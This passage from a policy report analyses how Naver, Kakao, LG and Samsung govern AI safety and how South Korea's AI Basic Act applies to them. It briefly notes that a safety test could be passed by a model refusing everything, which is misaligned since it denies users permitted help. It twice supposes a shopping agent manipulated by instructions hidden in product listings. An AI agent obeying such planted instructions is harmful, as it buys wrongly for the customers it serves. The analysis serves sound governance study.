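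Naver, LG and Kakao do not describe a separate approval step for publishing model weights. This is the most serious weakness in how they respond to risk, because a faulty model may stay in circulation for years after its weights are published, whereas a company can switch off a faulty feature in its own chatbot the same day.

LG publishes its models, and the heads of LG AI Research argue that open access stops a few early leaders from keeping the benefits of AI and leaving everyone else dependent on them. Outside researchers can also inspect an open model and find faults that its developer missed. These are good reasons to publish models that have passed a suitable test, but they don't cover what LG would do with one that failed.

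### What the licences forbid

The companies can still attach conditions to a download, and Naver's have become stricter. Naver's *HyperCLOVA X SEED Model License Agreement* (2025), which covers models released in April 2025, prohibits illegal uses such as unlawful surveillance but only "encourages" users to reduce bias and harm.

By December 2025, when Naver released a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, it had made reducing harm an obligation and added a detailed list of forbidden uses. The licence on the page for Naver's *HyperCLOVAX-SEED-Think-32B* prohibits malicious code, illegal weapons, nuclear technology, the operation of critical infrastructure, and attempts to bypass Naver's safety measures. It doesn't name biological or chemical weapons, but the ban on illegal weapons should cover them.

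The list also forbids unlicensed medical services. A start-up that used Naver's model to build the medical adviser described above would break the licence unless it had the necessary authorisation. Naver could then end the licence, which would require the start-up to stop using the model and delete it. Anyone who passes the model on must include the same restrictions.

Such terms probably work best against established companies, which can be identified and taken to arbitration. They are much less useful against an anonymous user who wants to write malicious code, because someone prepared to commit a serious crime is unlikely to worry about breaching a licence. Naver provides an email address for reporting violations, but it would usually have to rely on other people to notice them.

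The licence does require companies to ask Naver for permission first if they have more than 10 million monthly users or if their products compete with Naver's. Naver therefore has a way to control access when its business is at stake. It could at least require permission for a model with dangerous specialist abilities, though this would be harder to enforce against individuals.

LG Management Development Institute's *EXAONE AI Model License Agreement 1.2* allowed people to use EXAONE only for research and education, and prohibited using it to cause physical, mental or financial harm. If they broke the terms, LG could end the licence, and they then had to destroy every copy and confirm this in writing.

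K-EXAONE 2.0, released on 31 July 2026, has the much more permissive Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence with no list of forbidden uses. In its announcement, LG AI Research says the change allows commercial use "without restrictions". On the model's page, however, it tells users not to engage in malicious activities that would produce outputs contrary to its ethical principles. That instruction probably does not bind anyone, because the Apache licence contains no such condition.

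The model's size offers some protection for now. LG's instructions for running it use 16 Nvidia H200 chips, far more than most people have at home, though a company or a well-funded group could rent them. LG has relaxed its conditions for this model, its largest and most capable, so the main remaining obstacle to misuse is the cost of computing.

Kakao released four Kanana 1.5 models under Apache 2.0 in May 2025 (Kakao, 2025), while *kanana-2-1.3b-base* comes under the company's own Kanana License (Kakao, 2026). Writing its own licence at least lets Kakao set conditions on how people use its models.

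### Protecting unreleased weights

A company that keeps a model private also has to stop people from stealing it. The third Frontier Commitment covers this, but Naver's two frameworks and Samsung's have no rule on protecting model weights. Kakao promises in general terms to defend its AI systems and data from outside attack.

The omission undermines Naver's 2024 matrix, because opening a system only to authorised users does little good if an intruder can copy the weights and run the model elsewhere. A theft would have much the same effect as an open-weight release, except that Naver might not know about it.

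Every phone sold with one of Samsung's on-device models contains the model's weights, so protecting them depends on the phone's security as well as that of Samsung's own servers. The models are small, and the harm from a theft would probably be limited. Even so, Samsung's framework covers attacks on the model's behaviour and the security of its training data, and a rule for the weights would be a reasonable addition.

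## Who decides and what outsiders can check

Someone other than the testers usually decides whether a fault is serious enough to delay a launch, and that person may be under pressure to release the product on time. Signatories to the Frontier Commitments agree to assign roles and responsibilities for safety (the sixth commitment) and to explain how outsiders take part (the eighth). Naver, Kakao, LG AI Research and Samsung all name the bodies that handle AI risk, but they are much less clear about what those bodies can forbid.

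### Naver's three layers

Naver's 2026 framework divides responsibility into three layers. The teams that plan and run a service apply the framework day to day. The AI Safety Center, which Naver set up in March 2026, guides and trains them. It is part of the chief responsibility officer's organisation, as is a risk management working group. The board of directors makes the final decisions through its risk management committee.

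The first two layers work together through CHEC 2.0, the "Consultation on Human-centered AI's Ethics and Safety Considerations". Naver published the original CHEC in 2022 to check services against its ethics principles, and has now added safety. Suppose a team finds that sellers can trick its shopping agent with hidden instructions. The team would raise the fault with the AI Safety Center, and the two would work out a fix. If they disagreed about whether the fix was good enough, the board's committee could decide.

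Naver doesn't explain how the dispute would reach the committee. In 2024, it assigned the working group to decide which issues to raise with the board. The 2026 framework keeps the working group but no longer gives it that task, and Naver doesn't specify which risks the board must hear about. Naver also doesn't give the AI Safety Center the power to hold back a service, so a team could in principle launch one over the Center's objections. The board can presumably stop any launch, but it cannot examine every new feature, so it depends heavily on what managers choose to tell it.

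The 2024 process also ended with the board, but it started with a different body, the Future AI Center. Naver created the center in January 2024 directly under its chief executive, according to Asia Economy's *Naver Establishes AI Safety Research Organization Directly Under CEO Choi Su-yeon*. The center was responsible for advancing AI technology as well as making it safer. Its head, Ha Jung-woo, also led Naver Cloud's AI Innovation Center and oversaw AI strategy with a team of about 100. The reporting line meant safety concerns could go directly to the chief executive, but Ha was responsible for both raising them and building the technology.

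The new Center is better placed to object. The CRO, Yoo Bong-seok, oversees company-wide policy and risk management, according to ZDNet Korea's *네이버, C레벨 리더 3명 추가 선임…그룹 역량 통합·시너지 확대*. A former newspaper journalist, he ran Naver's media services and then its service operations before taking over policy and risk in 2024. He will probably rely on the Center for technical judgement, but launching AI products is not his main job.

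Naver says the Center "maintains its independence" but doesn't explain how. The framework lacks two provisions that would each make this claim stronger: a right for the Center's head to take a concern to the board without the CRO's approval, and a requirement that Naver record its reasons for launching a service against the Center's advice.

### Kakao, LG and Samsung

Kakao set up an AI safety organisation and introduced its AI Safety Initiative in 2024 (Kakao, 2025). It also reorganised the committee that oversaw technology ethics across the group. The old committee inspected affiliates' ethics work, while the new Group Technology Ethics Subcommittee looks for risks in advance and manages policy for the whole group, according to Asia Economy's *Kakao Publishes '2024 Group Technology Ethics Report'... Enhancing Safety and Transparency*. The subcommittee introduced the release checklist, which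 requires the chief executive's approval.

Of the four companies, Kakao therefore states most clearly who can stop a release. But a chief executive also has to make the business grow. In Kakao's 2024 ESG (environmental, social and governance) report, its chief executive, Shina Chung, promises both to speed up the move to AI services and to manage their risks responsibly. These aims will sometimes conflict, so it matters whether the safety team must also approve a release.

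LG AI Research's AI Ethics Committee, made up of internal executives, reviews ethical issues and makes the final decisions. Below it, an AI Ethics Office runs the impact assessments and plans policy. In 2025 the company added an AI Safety Task Force of specialists in ethics, policy, model research and service planning. The ethics officers set standards, the researchers turn them into technical measures, and the service managers report risks that users might face. Ethics officers from LG's main affiliates also meet every quarter to compare problems and new regulations.

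LG says the task force made its EXAONE models and ChatEXAONE service safer. EXAONE's score on LG's own benchmark rose a lot, which is consistent with that claim, but the benchmark is also part of LG's safety work.

At Samsung, the main body is the AI Governance Council, whose members include the AI Strategy Team, Samsung Research and the Compliance Team. Samsung says the council supports and oversees AI development and takes important issues to the AI Strategy Committee, which the chief executive chairs. Samsung's framework does not specify who decides when testers and developers disagree. This structure partly fills that gap, but Samsung does not define an "important" issue, so the council could settle a dispute without referring it to the committee.

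| Company | Who handles safety | Who makes the final decision | Separation from the product side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naver | Service teams and the AI Safety Center | The board's risk management committee | The Center is under the CRO, outside the service teams |
| Kakao | AI safety organisation and service teams | The chief executive, for the release checklist | The chief executive also runs the business |
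| LG AI Research | AI Ethics Office and AI Safety Task Force | AI Ethics Committee | The committee consists of internal executives |
| Samsung | AI Governance Council | AI Strategy Committee | The chief executive chairs the committee |

Completely separating safety staff from product teams would have drawbacks. The people who build a service know best how it can fail, and a distant safety office may ask for changes that don't work. LG's mixed task force therefore makes sense for finding and fixing faults. But the final decision on release requires someone who can accept a delay without missing their own targets. A company could keep mixed teams for repairs and give a separate officer the power to block a launch. None of the four companies describes such an officer.

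### Audits and whistleblowing

Audits and whistleblowing channels matter for voluntary frameworks because outsiders rarely see the internal decisions that would show whether a company has followed its own rules. An audit lets an independent party inspect the company's records, and a whistleblowing channel lets employees report a broken rule without risking their jobs.

Naver's two frameworks provide for neither. In 2026, Naver promised to consult "independent external experts" on safety evaluations and key decisions. Their advice could improve its decisions, but Naver does not promise to publish the advice or to explain why it rejects any of it. These experts may also see only what Naver provides, whereas an auditor would normally choose which records to examine.

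Naver's Self-Regulation Committee, which works on protecting users and business partners, helped develop an AI safety framework, according to AI Matters' *Naver Releases Annual Report on AI Safety and Commerce Improvements*. The committee met only seven times in the period its report covers, and also dealt with matters such as how quickly sellers are paid. At that pace, it could help shape policy but could hardly follow individual launches.

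Kakao has an internal reporting system and an independent Compliance and Trust Committee, which supports legal compliance at its affiliates. Kakao (2025) presents both as part of its general governance. A Kakao engineer who saw a colleague mark a skipped safety check as done could presumably use the reporting system, but it is less clear whether breaking a voluntary AI rule would count as a violation.

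LG has an Advocacy Network of employees who help plan ethics seminars and suggest improvements to AI ethics policy. This gives staff a say, but an employee reporting a manager who ignored a serious test result would need much more protection than one making suggestions. Samsung has required all employees to take AI ethics training since 2024, which should help them recognise problems, but its ethics page does not describe a channel for reporting them.

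### Whether the companies follow their own rules

Naver's 2024 scale implied about eight quarterly reviews for loss of control. In late 2024, when the first should have been complete, Ha Jung-woo credited the company with "effectively enforcing specific and realistic safety policies" in a statement Naver published, but he did not mention a review. The 2026 framework gives no review results, and 정 does not mention the reviews in his account of Naver's September 2026 progress report. These sources do not show that Naver carried out any of the reviews, though it may have carried out all eight without publishing the results.

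The progress report contains more about current practice. Naver's N-ASET toolkit evaluates answers for usability as well as harm. This is an improvement on a test like LG's KGC-Safety, which a model could probably pass by refusing everything. The report also includes examples of how Naver tells users of its shopping agent and weather service that they are dealing with AI.

Edaily's *네이버, AI 안전도 서비스별로 관리한다…110개 위험 쪼개고 1만건 검증* (2026) puts the scale of the work at 110 risks and 10,000 checks. If Naver spread the checks evenly, each risk would receive

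10,000 ÷ 110 ≈ 91 checks.

Ninety-one checks would be about nine times as many as the ten questions LG uses for each category. But a service that gave a dangerous answer 3 per cent of the time would pass all 91 about one time in 16 (0.97^91 ≈ 0.06). The number of checks matters less than how many the services failed and what Naver did about the failures.

Naver's main example is AI Tab. Lee reports that Naver says it used CHEC 2.0 to review the service at every stage from design to launch. This claim is harder to assess because AI Tab's beta began in April 2026, a month after Naver set up the AI Safety Center, and Naver didn't publish the new framework until July. The company could have used an early version of CHEC 2.0, or relied on the original process for the design stage. Naver could settle the question by publishing the dates of the reviews and one or two changes that resulted from them.

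LG provides the most detailed evidence, reporting how many risks it found in its projects and that it carried out 82 per cent of the planned measures. But LG itself decides what counts as a risk and when a measure is "implemented", and an easy measure can count as much as a difficult one.

Kakao reported 40 technology ethics activities across the group in 2024. The affiliates are therefore doing something, but the total combines so many kinds of activity that readers can learn little from it about whether the release checklist works. More useful figures would be how many services went through the checklist, how many failed at first and how long Kakao delayed them.

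An outside firm, BSI Korea, checked the data in Kakao's 2024 ESG report, except for the section on the wider Kakao group. It provided "moderate" assurance, the lower of the two levels in the standard it used. This check makes the report more reliable, but BSI did not test Kakao's AI models.

Samsung has described a safety diagnosis covering malfunctions, misuse, leaks of personal information, harmful content, bias and "dangerous information". The last category could include help with weapons, which Samsung's framework does not mention. Samsung also says it discards biased data and monitors its services for unfairness. The same page gives no figures for how much data it has discarded or how many problems its red team has found.

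| Company | Published detail | The company's own claim | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naver | 110 risk items; examples of AI labels | It reviewed AI Tab from design to launch | Dates and findings of reviews, including those due under the 2024 scale |
| Kakao | New policies and a count of activities | Services must go through the checklist | Numbers of services that failed or launched late |
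| LG AI Research | Risks found and measures completed, by area | It carried out 82 per cent of measures | An outside check on a sample of projects |
| Samsung | The structure of its council and committee | It tests for the main risks of generative AI | Red team results and the fixes that followed |

### The Korean AI Safety Institute

The government opened the Korean AI Safety Institute in November 2024. In early 2025 its director, Kim Myung-joo, announced that the institute would build a risk management system with companies including LG AI Research, Naver and Kakao. He described the system as a tool for detecting and analysing hidden risks in AI and working out how to reduce them. He said that even the developers do not fully understand the dangers in their systems.

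Kim also planned for the institute to evaluate AI services and keep the results confidential, according to Asia Economy's *AI Safety Research Director*. One reasonable argument for confidentiality is that a company is more likely to share an unreleased model if a bad result won't be made public. Another is that a detailed account of a weakness could help attackers. The seventh Frontier Commitment similarly allows companies to withhold sensitive details from the public.

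But if everything about a test stays confidential, the public learns nothing from it. The institute could publish the model's name and version, the types of risk it examined and whether the developer fixed the main problems, without revealing how to exploit them.

The institute has published some of its findings. ROK-FORTRESS, its joint benchmark with Scale AI, placed models from Naver, Kakao and LG in the highest-risk group, so the institute is willing to publish results that embarrass South Korean companies.

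The institute's work with Kakao could go further. On 28 September 2026, the two signed an agreement under which Kakao supplies its models, its agents and the computing infrastructure, while the institute carries out the evaluations and improves the methods. The work has three stages, according to 심's *카카오, 인공지능안전연구소와 AI 안전성 평가 체계 구축*:

1. The institute tests language models before and after release.
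2. It extends the tests to agents and to models that handle more than text, such as images.
3. The two sides jointly develop tools for testing the safety of models and agents.

Testing before release is the most valuable part of the agreement, because Kakao can still fix the model or decide not to publish it. The agreement builds on a joint test of a 9.8-billion-parameter Kanana model in 2025.

Kakao and the institute will review the results together and negotiate how much to make public. Kakao therefore has some influence over what outsiders learn about its models. A better arrangement would set the minimum disclosure before the tests begin, when neither side knows whether the results will be good. The announcement also does not specify what happens if the institute finds a serious danger and Kakao still wants to release the model.

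The institute's role in helping companies may conflict with its role in testing them. Kim has said that he wants to act as a "Sherpa" who helps companies get their AI services into global markets. An institute that helps companies in this way can persuade them to take part in voluntary testing, but it may find it awkward to publish a result that would hurt their sales. Clear disclosure rules would help the public, and the institute would not have to renegotiate disclosure with each company.

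유 reports that Naver and Kakao now combine their own assessments with outside checks. Naver's outside checks include cooperation with the institute and the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), a South Korean standards and testing body. Naver's 2026 framework describes this cooperation mainly as taking part in safety discussions and sharing experience. This may well be useful, but it differs from letting the institute or the TTA test a model before release.

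### What the certificates cover

Several of the companies have certificates for AI ethics or management, but each covers a particular product or part of the business.

| Holder | Certificate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Naver | ISO/IEC 42001 | The management system behind AI Tab, including model development |
| Samsung's Digital Appliances Business | ISO/IEC 42001 | The management of AI in home appliances and related services |
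| LG Electronics | IEEE CertifAIEd | The ThinQ On home hub |

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. An auditor checks whether the organisation has suitable procedures for matters such as risk, security and ethics. The standard does not set a maximum rate of dangerous answers, so a company whose model performs badly on a safety benchmark can still meet the standard if it manages the problem properly.

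Naver's certificate is the closest thing to an outside audit of its new safety system. The assessment covered both model development and service operation, and cited CHEC 2.0 as an example of good practice, according to 심, in *네이버 'AI 탭', AI 경영시스템 국제표준 인증 획득*. This supports Naver's claim that it has a working process for AI Tab, but it does not show how often AI Tab gives harmful answers or whether the AI Safety Center could have stopped its launch. The certificate covers only AI Tab, though Naver plans to extend the same safety system to its other agents.

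Samsung says its certificate dates from 2023 and was the first of its kind in South Korea. The Korea Standards Association granted it after checking how the appliance business manages security, fairness, transparency and data quality from planning to disposal. The certificate does not cover Samsung's phones or its Gauss models in general.

LG's certificate comes from a programme run by the IEEE, an international engineering association. The ThinQ On hub, which connects household devices, met the programme's criteria on accountability, privacy, transparency and algorithmic bias. LG AI Research assessed the hub as one of the programme's authorised assessors, so one LG company was checking another's product. The IEEE's rules may limit how much this affects the result, but an assessor from outside the group would have been more convincing. The certificate does not cover LG's EXAONE models.

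## How the AI Basic Act bears on the frameworks

South Korea's AI Basic Act is law, unlike the companies' own frameworks, which they can change whenever they like. The National Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, and it came into force on 22 January 2026. It applies to companies that develop AI and to companies that build somebody else's AI into their products, including foreign companies whose systems affect users in South Korea. 유 reports that the Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the Act, estimates that it covers about 1,800 of the country's roughly 2,500 AI companies.

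Kim Kyeong-man, the ministry's head of AI policy, told reporters that more than 80 per cent of the Act's provisions promote AI, according to 유. Only a few articles impose duties on companies to protect safety or trust, and these articles fall into three groups.

| Duty | Articles | Systems that carry the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 31 | Generative AI and high-impact AI |
| Safety | 32 | High-performance AI, meaning the most powerful systems |
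| Care in sensitive uses | 33 to 35 | High-impact AI |

In its list of the Act's article headings, the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) uses "obligation" for transparency and safety but "responsibilities" for high-impact AI, which may indicate that the requirements differ in strength.

### Transparency

The transparency duty is the one Korean developers are most likely to encounter, because it applies to any product built on generative AI. The provider must tell users in advance that the product uses AI and must label what the AI produces.

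The ministry's January 2026 guideline allows providers to label output with an on-screen notice or a logo if it stays inside the service, according to 유. If users can take the output elsewhere, the provider must add either a visible mark or metadata (information stored inside the file). Output that people could mistake for something real, such as a fake video of a politician, needs a clearly recognisable label.

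Only the company that provides the AI product to users has these duties. A film studio that makes a film with a video generator counts as a user of AI, so it doesn't have to label the film under the Act. By the same logic, if a start-up builds a chatbot on LG's open-weight K-EXAONE 2.0, the start-up, not LG, has to inform the chatbot's users.

### Which systems Article 32 covers

Article 32 is the closest thing in South Korean law to the Frontier Commitments. It applies only to a system that meets three conditions at once, as BSA's *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026) sets out. BSA is a software industry association whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The conditions are:

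1. The computation used to train the system adds up to at least 10^26 FLOP.
2. The company builds and operates the system with the most advanced AI technology.
3. The system could have a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety and fundamental rights.

The enforcement decree sets the compute threshold. A separate ministry notice is supposed to explain how companies comply, but the ministry was still consulting on a draft in August 2026, seven months after the Act took effect. The details here come from that draft, so the final notice could differ.

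The ministry took the 10^26 FLOP figure from a US national security memorandum, according to The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. The European Union's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, one-tenth of that.

The second condition is relative, like the definition of frontier AI in the Frontier Commitments. A model that passes 10^26 FLOP in a few years could still fall outside Article 32 because better technology exists by then. The third condition depends on a judgement about risk made before the company has done the risk assessment that Article 32 requires. A developer that wanted to avoid the duty could argue that its model isn't dangerous enough, and the ministry would need evidence to show otherwise.

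In September 2025, the ministry stated that no model in South Korea or abroad met the compute standard, though it expected such models soon. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power used to train AI models, estimates that some American models exceed 10^26 FLOP. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so neither the ministry nor Epoch AI can prove its claim.

Kim's statement in January 2026 was easier to defend. He said that no AI anywhere met the criteria for high-performance AI, and that the ministry would consider the level of technology and other conditions as well as compute. A model could therefore exceed the compute threshold and still fall outside Article 32. But it would be strange if the largest American models failed the other two conditions, since they use the most advanced technology and their developers warn of severe risks. Models have kept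 growing since January, so Kim's statement is less believable in late 2026.

### How far Korean models are from the line

K-EXAONE 2.0, LG's largest model, is the best Korean model to test against the Act's training compute threshold. It has 750 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion to process each token, so an estimate of its training compute should count only those active parameters.

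To reach 10^26 FLOP at about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, K-EXAONE 2.0 would have needed

10^26 ÷ (6 × 37 billion) ≈ 450 trillion training tokens.

The first K-EXAONE, with 23 billion active parameters, would have needed about 725 trillion. Suppose that LG trained K-EXAONE 2.0 on 40 trillion tokens, which would be a very large amount of text. The total would be

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^13) ≈ 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP,

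or about 9 per cent of the South Korean line.

The formula covers only the main training run. The draft notice also counts fine-tuning and data preparation, but even if these doubled the total, the model would remain far below 10^26. If all 750 billion parameters were counted by mistake, however, 22 trillion tokens would be enough to cross that threshold. The ministry will need to specify which parameter count to use.

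Under a European-style threshold of 10^25 FLOP, K-EXAONE 2.0 would be borderline. It would cross the threshold if it were trained on about 45 trillion tokens, or fewer if fine-tuning compute also counted. The choice of threshold therefore determines whether South Korea's largest models are close to having a legal safety duty or far from it.

LG may soon cross the 10^26 FLOP threshold. If its training compute started at 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP and grew fivefold a year, roughly the pace of the leading developers in recent years, it would reach the threshold in about a year and a half. This is only an illustration, since nobody outside LG knows whether it can afford to grow that fast.

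### Crossing the line with somebody else's model

Article 32 could also apply to a Korean company that has not trained a large model from scratch. Under the draft notice, the duty applies to the developer of a high-performance system and to any company that turns a smaller system into one through a "substantial change".

Suppose a foreign developer publishes a model trained with 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the 10^26 threshold, and a Korean company then fine-tunes it with another 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 1.01 × 10^26, so the Korean company would bear every duty in Article 32 and the original developer would bear none, although the Korean company did only 5 per cent of the computation.

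BSA objects that the second company can't assess risks from the original training, because it usually has no access to the training data or early test results. BSA wants the duty to cover only the risks that a company's own changes create. The objection is fair, but this would leave a gap if nobody had to assess the finished model. A better rule might require the second company to test that model for dangerous abilities, which it can do without knowing how the first company trained it.

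The draft also excludes computation that did not materially contribute to the model's performance. It does not define a material contribution or a substantial change. A failed training run would presumably not count, but it is less clear whether a run counts if the developer used its results only to choose better settings for the next one.

Few companies are likely to cross the threshold this way. Ordinary fine-tuning needs a tiny fraction of 5 × 10^24 operations, which is more than half the computation in the hypothetical training run for K-EXAONE 2.0. The rule still matters to Naver, which combines its own models with external ones, because a company that adapts an external model has to know how much computation was used to train that model.

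### What Article 32 requires

A developer covered by Article 32 must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI system's life cycle. It must also set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results of this work to the minister.

The draft notice sets three deadlines for incidents. Suppose a company learns at nine in the morning on 1 March that its AI agent has caused serious harm:

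1. The company reports the incident to the ministry within 24 hours, so by nine in the morning on 2 March.
2. It reports its first response within seven days of that report, by 9 March.
3. It reports the outcome within 15 days of the first report, by 17 March. This report covers the cause, the damage, the removal of any remaining risk and a plan to prevent a repeat.

The ministry has shortened the first deadline considerably. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a September 2025 draft that allowed seven days after a serious incident. The draft also required a first safety submission within three months of a company confirming that its system qualified, an update within a month of a material change, and a new submission every year.

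BSA wants more time to report incidents, pointing out that the European Union normally allows 15 days for a serious incident and that California's law on frontier models allows the same except when someone is in imminent danger. It also finds the definition of an incident too vague. The draft refers to harm to people's fundamental rights, which under South Korea's constitution include privacy, property, free expression and the choice of an occupation, so a company could struggle to tell a reportable incident from an ordinary wrong answer.

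A more interesting objection is that the draft could give companies a reason to recognise fewer risks. It defines an incident to include a "risk" that has actually come about, and every such event might have to be reported. The ministry could avoid this problem by defining incidents by their consequences, such as a death or a serious injury. The argument holds even though the association's members would benefit from looser rules.

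The duty to remove the remaining risk would be particularly hard to meet for an open-weight model. If a Korean developer published a model above the threshold and criminals used it in an attack, the developer could correct its own copy within 15 days, but not the copies that people had downloaded. The draft, as BSA describes it, has no special provision for open-weight models.

Article 32 requires a developer to assess and reduce risks, but it sets no capability threshold and specifies no test result that should stop a release. The Korean frameworks most clearly lack these same things. A company could meet all its duties to assess, monitor and report while leaving its managers to decide whether to stop a release. Article 32 would add deadlines for reporting incidents and an outside body that receives the results, both of which the frameworks lack.

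### The duties for high-impact AI

Articles 33 to 35 apply to high-impact AI in ten sensitive fields, including energy, healthcare, transport, education, hiring, loan decisions and public services. A system in one of these fields is not automatically high-impact, because the ministry also considers how serious the risk is.

The law firm Cooley lists what the Act requires of a company with a high-impact system. It must:

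- check before launch whether the system is high-impact, and ask the ministry if necessary
- explain the system's results, the main criteria behind them and, in summary, its training data
- prepare and carry out a plan to protect users
- make sure that people can supervise the system and intervene
- keep records of what it has done for safety and trust

The company must also make an effort to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it in a product. The words "make an effort" make this duty weaker than the others, since a company could fall short of a full assessment without clearly breaking the law.

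If a company asks the ministry whether its system is high-impact, a panel of experts can advise, but the government makes the decision.

In January 2026, Kim said that a system counts as high-impact only if it works fully automatically. A tool that recommends job applicants or helps a bank assess a loan is outside the rules as long as a person makes the final decision. As an example of a system that might qualify, he gave a vehicle at level 4 of driving automation or above, which can drive itself without a human driver in at least some conditions. The government believed that no domestic service yet qualified, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*.

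This reading makes the law much narrower than the list of fields suggests, and companies could easily exploit it. A bank could have an employee approve each loan decision with a click. If the employee handles 400 cases a day and almost never disagrees with the AI, applicants are hardly better off than under full automation, but the bank avoids the duties to explain its decisions and protect its users. People also tend to trust a system that is usually right, so even an honest reviewer can miss its mistakes.

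The ministry could close this gap by asking whether the reviewer has enough time, information and authority to overrule the AI. The ministry is revising its guidelines on high-impact AI to make the criteria more specific, according to 유.

### Fines and the grace period

The maximum fine under the Act is 30 million won, about US$20,000. Cooley names three kinds of breach that can lead to one:

1. failing to tell users that a product uses AI
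2. failing to appoint a representative in South Korea, which applies to large foreign companies
3. disobeying a corrective order or refusing an inspection

Failure to assess risks under Article 32 is not among the breaches on Cooley's list. The ministry would first have to order the developer to correct the failure, and could fine the developer only if it disobeyed. The same applies to most of the high-impact duties. The Korea Herald reports that under the whole law, only companies that ignore an order can be fined, though the ministry seems able to impose fines for the first two breaches on Cooley's list without an order.

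Such a fine would make no difference to a company the size of Samsung, since delaying a phone by a single day would probably cost it more. The order is a stronger tool, because the ministry can suspend a service that threatens safety. A suspension would hurt Naver far more than a fine, and publicly disobeying one would also damage its reputation. An order would have little effect on an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

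The government has also promised a grace period of at least a year. In September 2025, The Asia Business Daily reported that the ministry could still investigate companies and order corrections during this period, but would not fine them. 심 reports that by January 2026 the ministry had suspended investigations as well, except in cases such as deaths or serious human rights violations. Instead, it offers companies confidential advice through a support desk.

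The later version leaves very little enforcement in the first year. A developer that skipped a risk assessment would ordinarily face no investigation, so the ministry would have trouble finding out. The exceptions apply only after someone has suffered serious harm, which Article 32 is largely meant to prevent. The minimum period ends on 22 January 2027, and officials have said they may extend it depending on international standards and market conditions.

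There are reasonable arguments for lenient enforcement at first. Many of the companies are small, the ministry has not finished its guidance, and a company that asks for advice in good faith should not have to fear a fine for what it reveals. These arguments are much weaker for Article 32, which would apply only to developers rich enough to train a model above 10^26 FLOP.

### Changes to the Act in 2026

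The National Assembly amended the Act before it took effect. Some changes applied from January, and the rest came into force on 21 July 2026. They mainly concern access to AI and its use by public bodies. For example, the draft of the accompanying decree added job seekers, farmers and fishers to the groups who may need help using AI, according to 심. The draft also created a way to confirm which AI products public buyers should consider first.

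Public procurement could influence companies more than the fines do. If public buyers asked for safety test results, developers would have a commercial reason to run the tests. The amendments don't appear to link procurement to safety testing in this way.

More substantial changes may follow. In March 2026, the ministry set up a study group of academics, industry associations and civil society organisations to propose improvements to the Act. BSA, a member, expects the group to consider whether training compute is still the right criterion and whether Article 32 should apply to models or to complete systems. BSA asked the ministry to delay the safety notice until the group finished, so that companies would not prepare for rules that might soon change.

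Waiting to issue the notice would avoid some wasted work, but it could be the riskier choice because a model might qualify before the instructions are issued. If the ministry is right that no model yet qualifies, a notice issued now would place very little burden on developers, and they would know what to expect before one of their models qualified.

On 6 November 2026, the national AI strategy committee decided that the government should amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). The exception is defence and security, which the Act does not cover and for which the government plans separate legislation. Ha Jung-woo, who chaired the meeting, ran Naver's Future AI Center when the company wrote its 2024 framework. He knows from experience what a developer can realistically promise, and he also comes from a company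 that the Act regulates.

The government seems reluctant to slow developers down. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, argued in September 2026 for responsible development rather than a slower pace, and the headline of 유's report quotes the view that South Korea cannot risk slowing down. The law's critics are more concerned with its gaps. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer, said on 16 November that it was still unclear who had which duties, according to 심. Kang also criticised the lack of procedures for deciding who is responsible when an AI system acts on its own and causes an accident, and for compensating the people it harms.

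That criticism applies to the agents that Naver and Kakao are introducing. If a shopping agent buys the wrong medicine because a seller hid instructions in a product description, the model's developer, the company running the agent, the seller and the customer who approved the purchase could all blame one another. The frameworks do not resolve this either, since a company's safety policy cannot determine who owes compensation to whom.

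### Where the law and Naver's framework meet

Naver's 2026 framework has the clearest links to the Act. Naver names the Act as one of its reasons for the rewrite and uses the Act's concept of high-impact AI to define the "special domain" in its assessment matrix.

The definition of a special-domain service could cover any service in a field such as healthcare, or only one that legally counts as high-impact AI. If Naver launched an assistant that drafts notes for doctors to check, the first reading would include it because it is used in healthcare, but the second would exclude it because a doctor makes the final decision.

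The first meaning fits the matrix better. Naver has a category for special-domain services with a low impact, which would make little sense if the domain contained only systems that count as high-impact under the law. The first meaning would also make Naver's rule stricter than the ministry's, because having a person in charge would not take a service out of the special domain. Under the second meaning, Naver's highest risk category could be empty for now, since the government knew of no domestic service that qualified as high-impact.

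The Act also requires more of a high-impact service than Naver's framework does. Naver promises to assess a service before launch and evaluate it further afterwards, but it does not specifically promise that a person will be able to intervene or that it will keep records of its safety work. According to The Asia Business Daily, a company with a high-impact service must also publish its measures for managing risk and protecting users. Naver's framework does not specify what the company would publish about a particular service. Naver would have to do these things by law anyway, but a team that relied only on the framework could miss them.

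The frameworks and the Act match most closely on transparency. In a section on user communication, Naver says it will tell people about its use of generative AI and add easily recognisable notices to output that they could mistake for real content. Both commitments correspond to Article 31. Naver's wording is a little softer than the law, because the company promises "reasonable explanations" that do not inconvenience users, while the Act requires the notice even if some users find it annoying.

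| System | Transparency (Article 31) | Safety (Article 32) | High-impact duties (Articles 33 to 35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naver's AI Tab | Yes | Only if a model behind it meets all three conditions | Unlikely, since search and shopping are not listed fields |
| Loan assistant with a human decision-maker | Yes, if it uses generative AI | No, at ordinary scale | No, on the ministry's reading |
| Fully self-driving car | Yes, if it counts as high-impact | No, at ordinary scale | Probably |
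| K-EXAONE 2.0 as a download | Falls on whoever builds a service with it | No, far below the line | Depends on how people use it |

The last row shows a weakness in how the Act covers open-weight models. LG decides how K-EXAONE 2.0 behaves at release, but most of the Act's duties fall on the companies that later build services with it. Someone who runs the model at home to write malicious code provides no service, so these duties would not apply to that person, although other laws could.

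### LG, Kakao and Samsung

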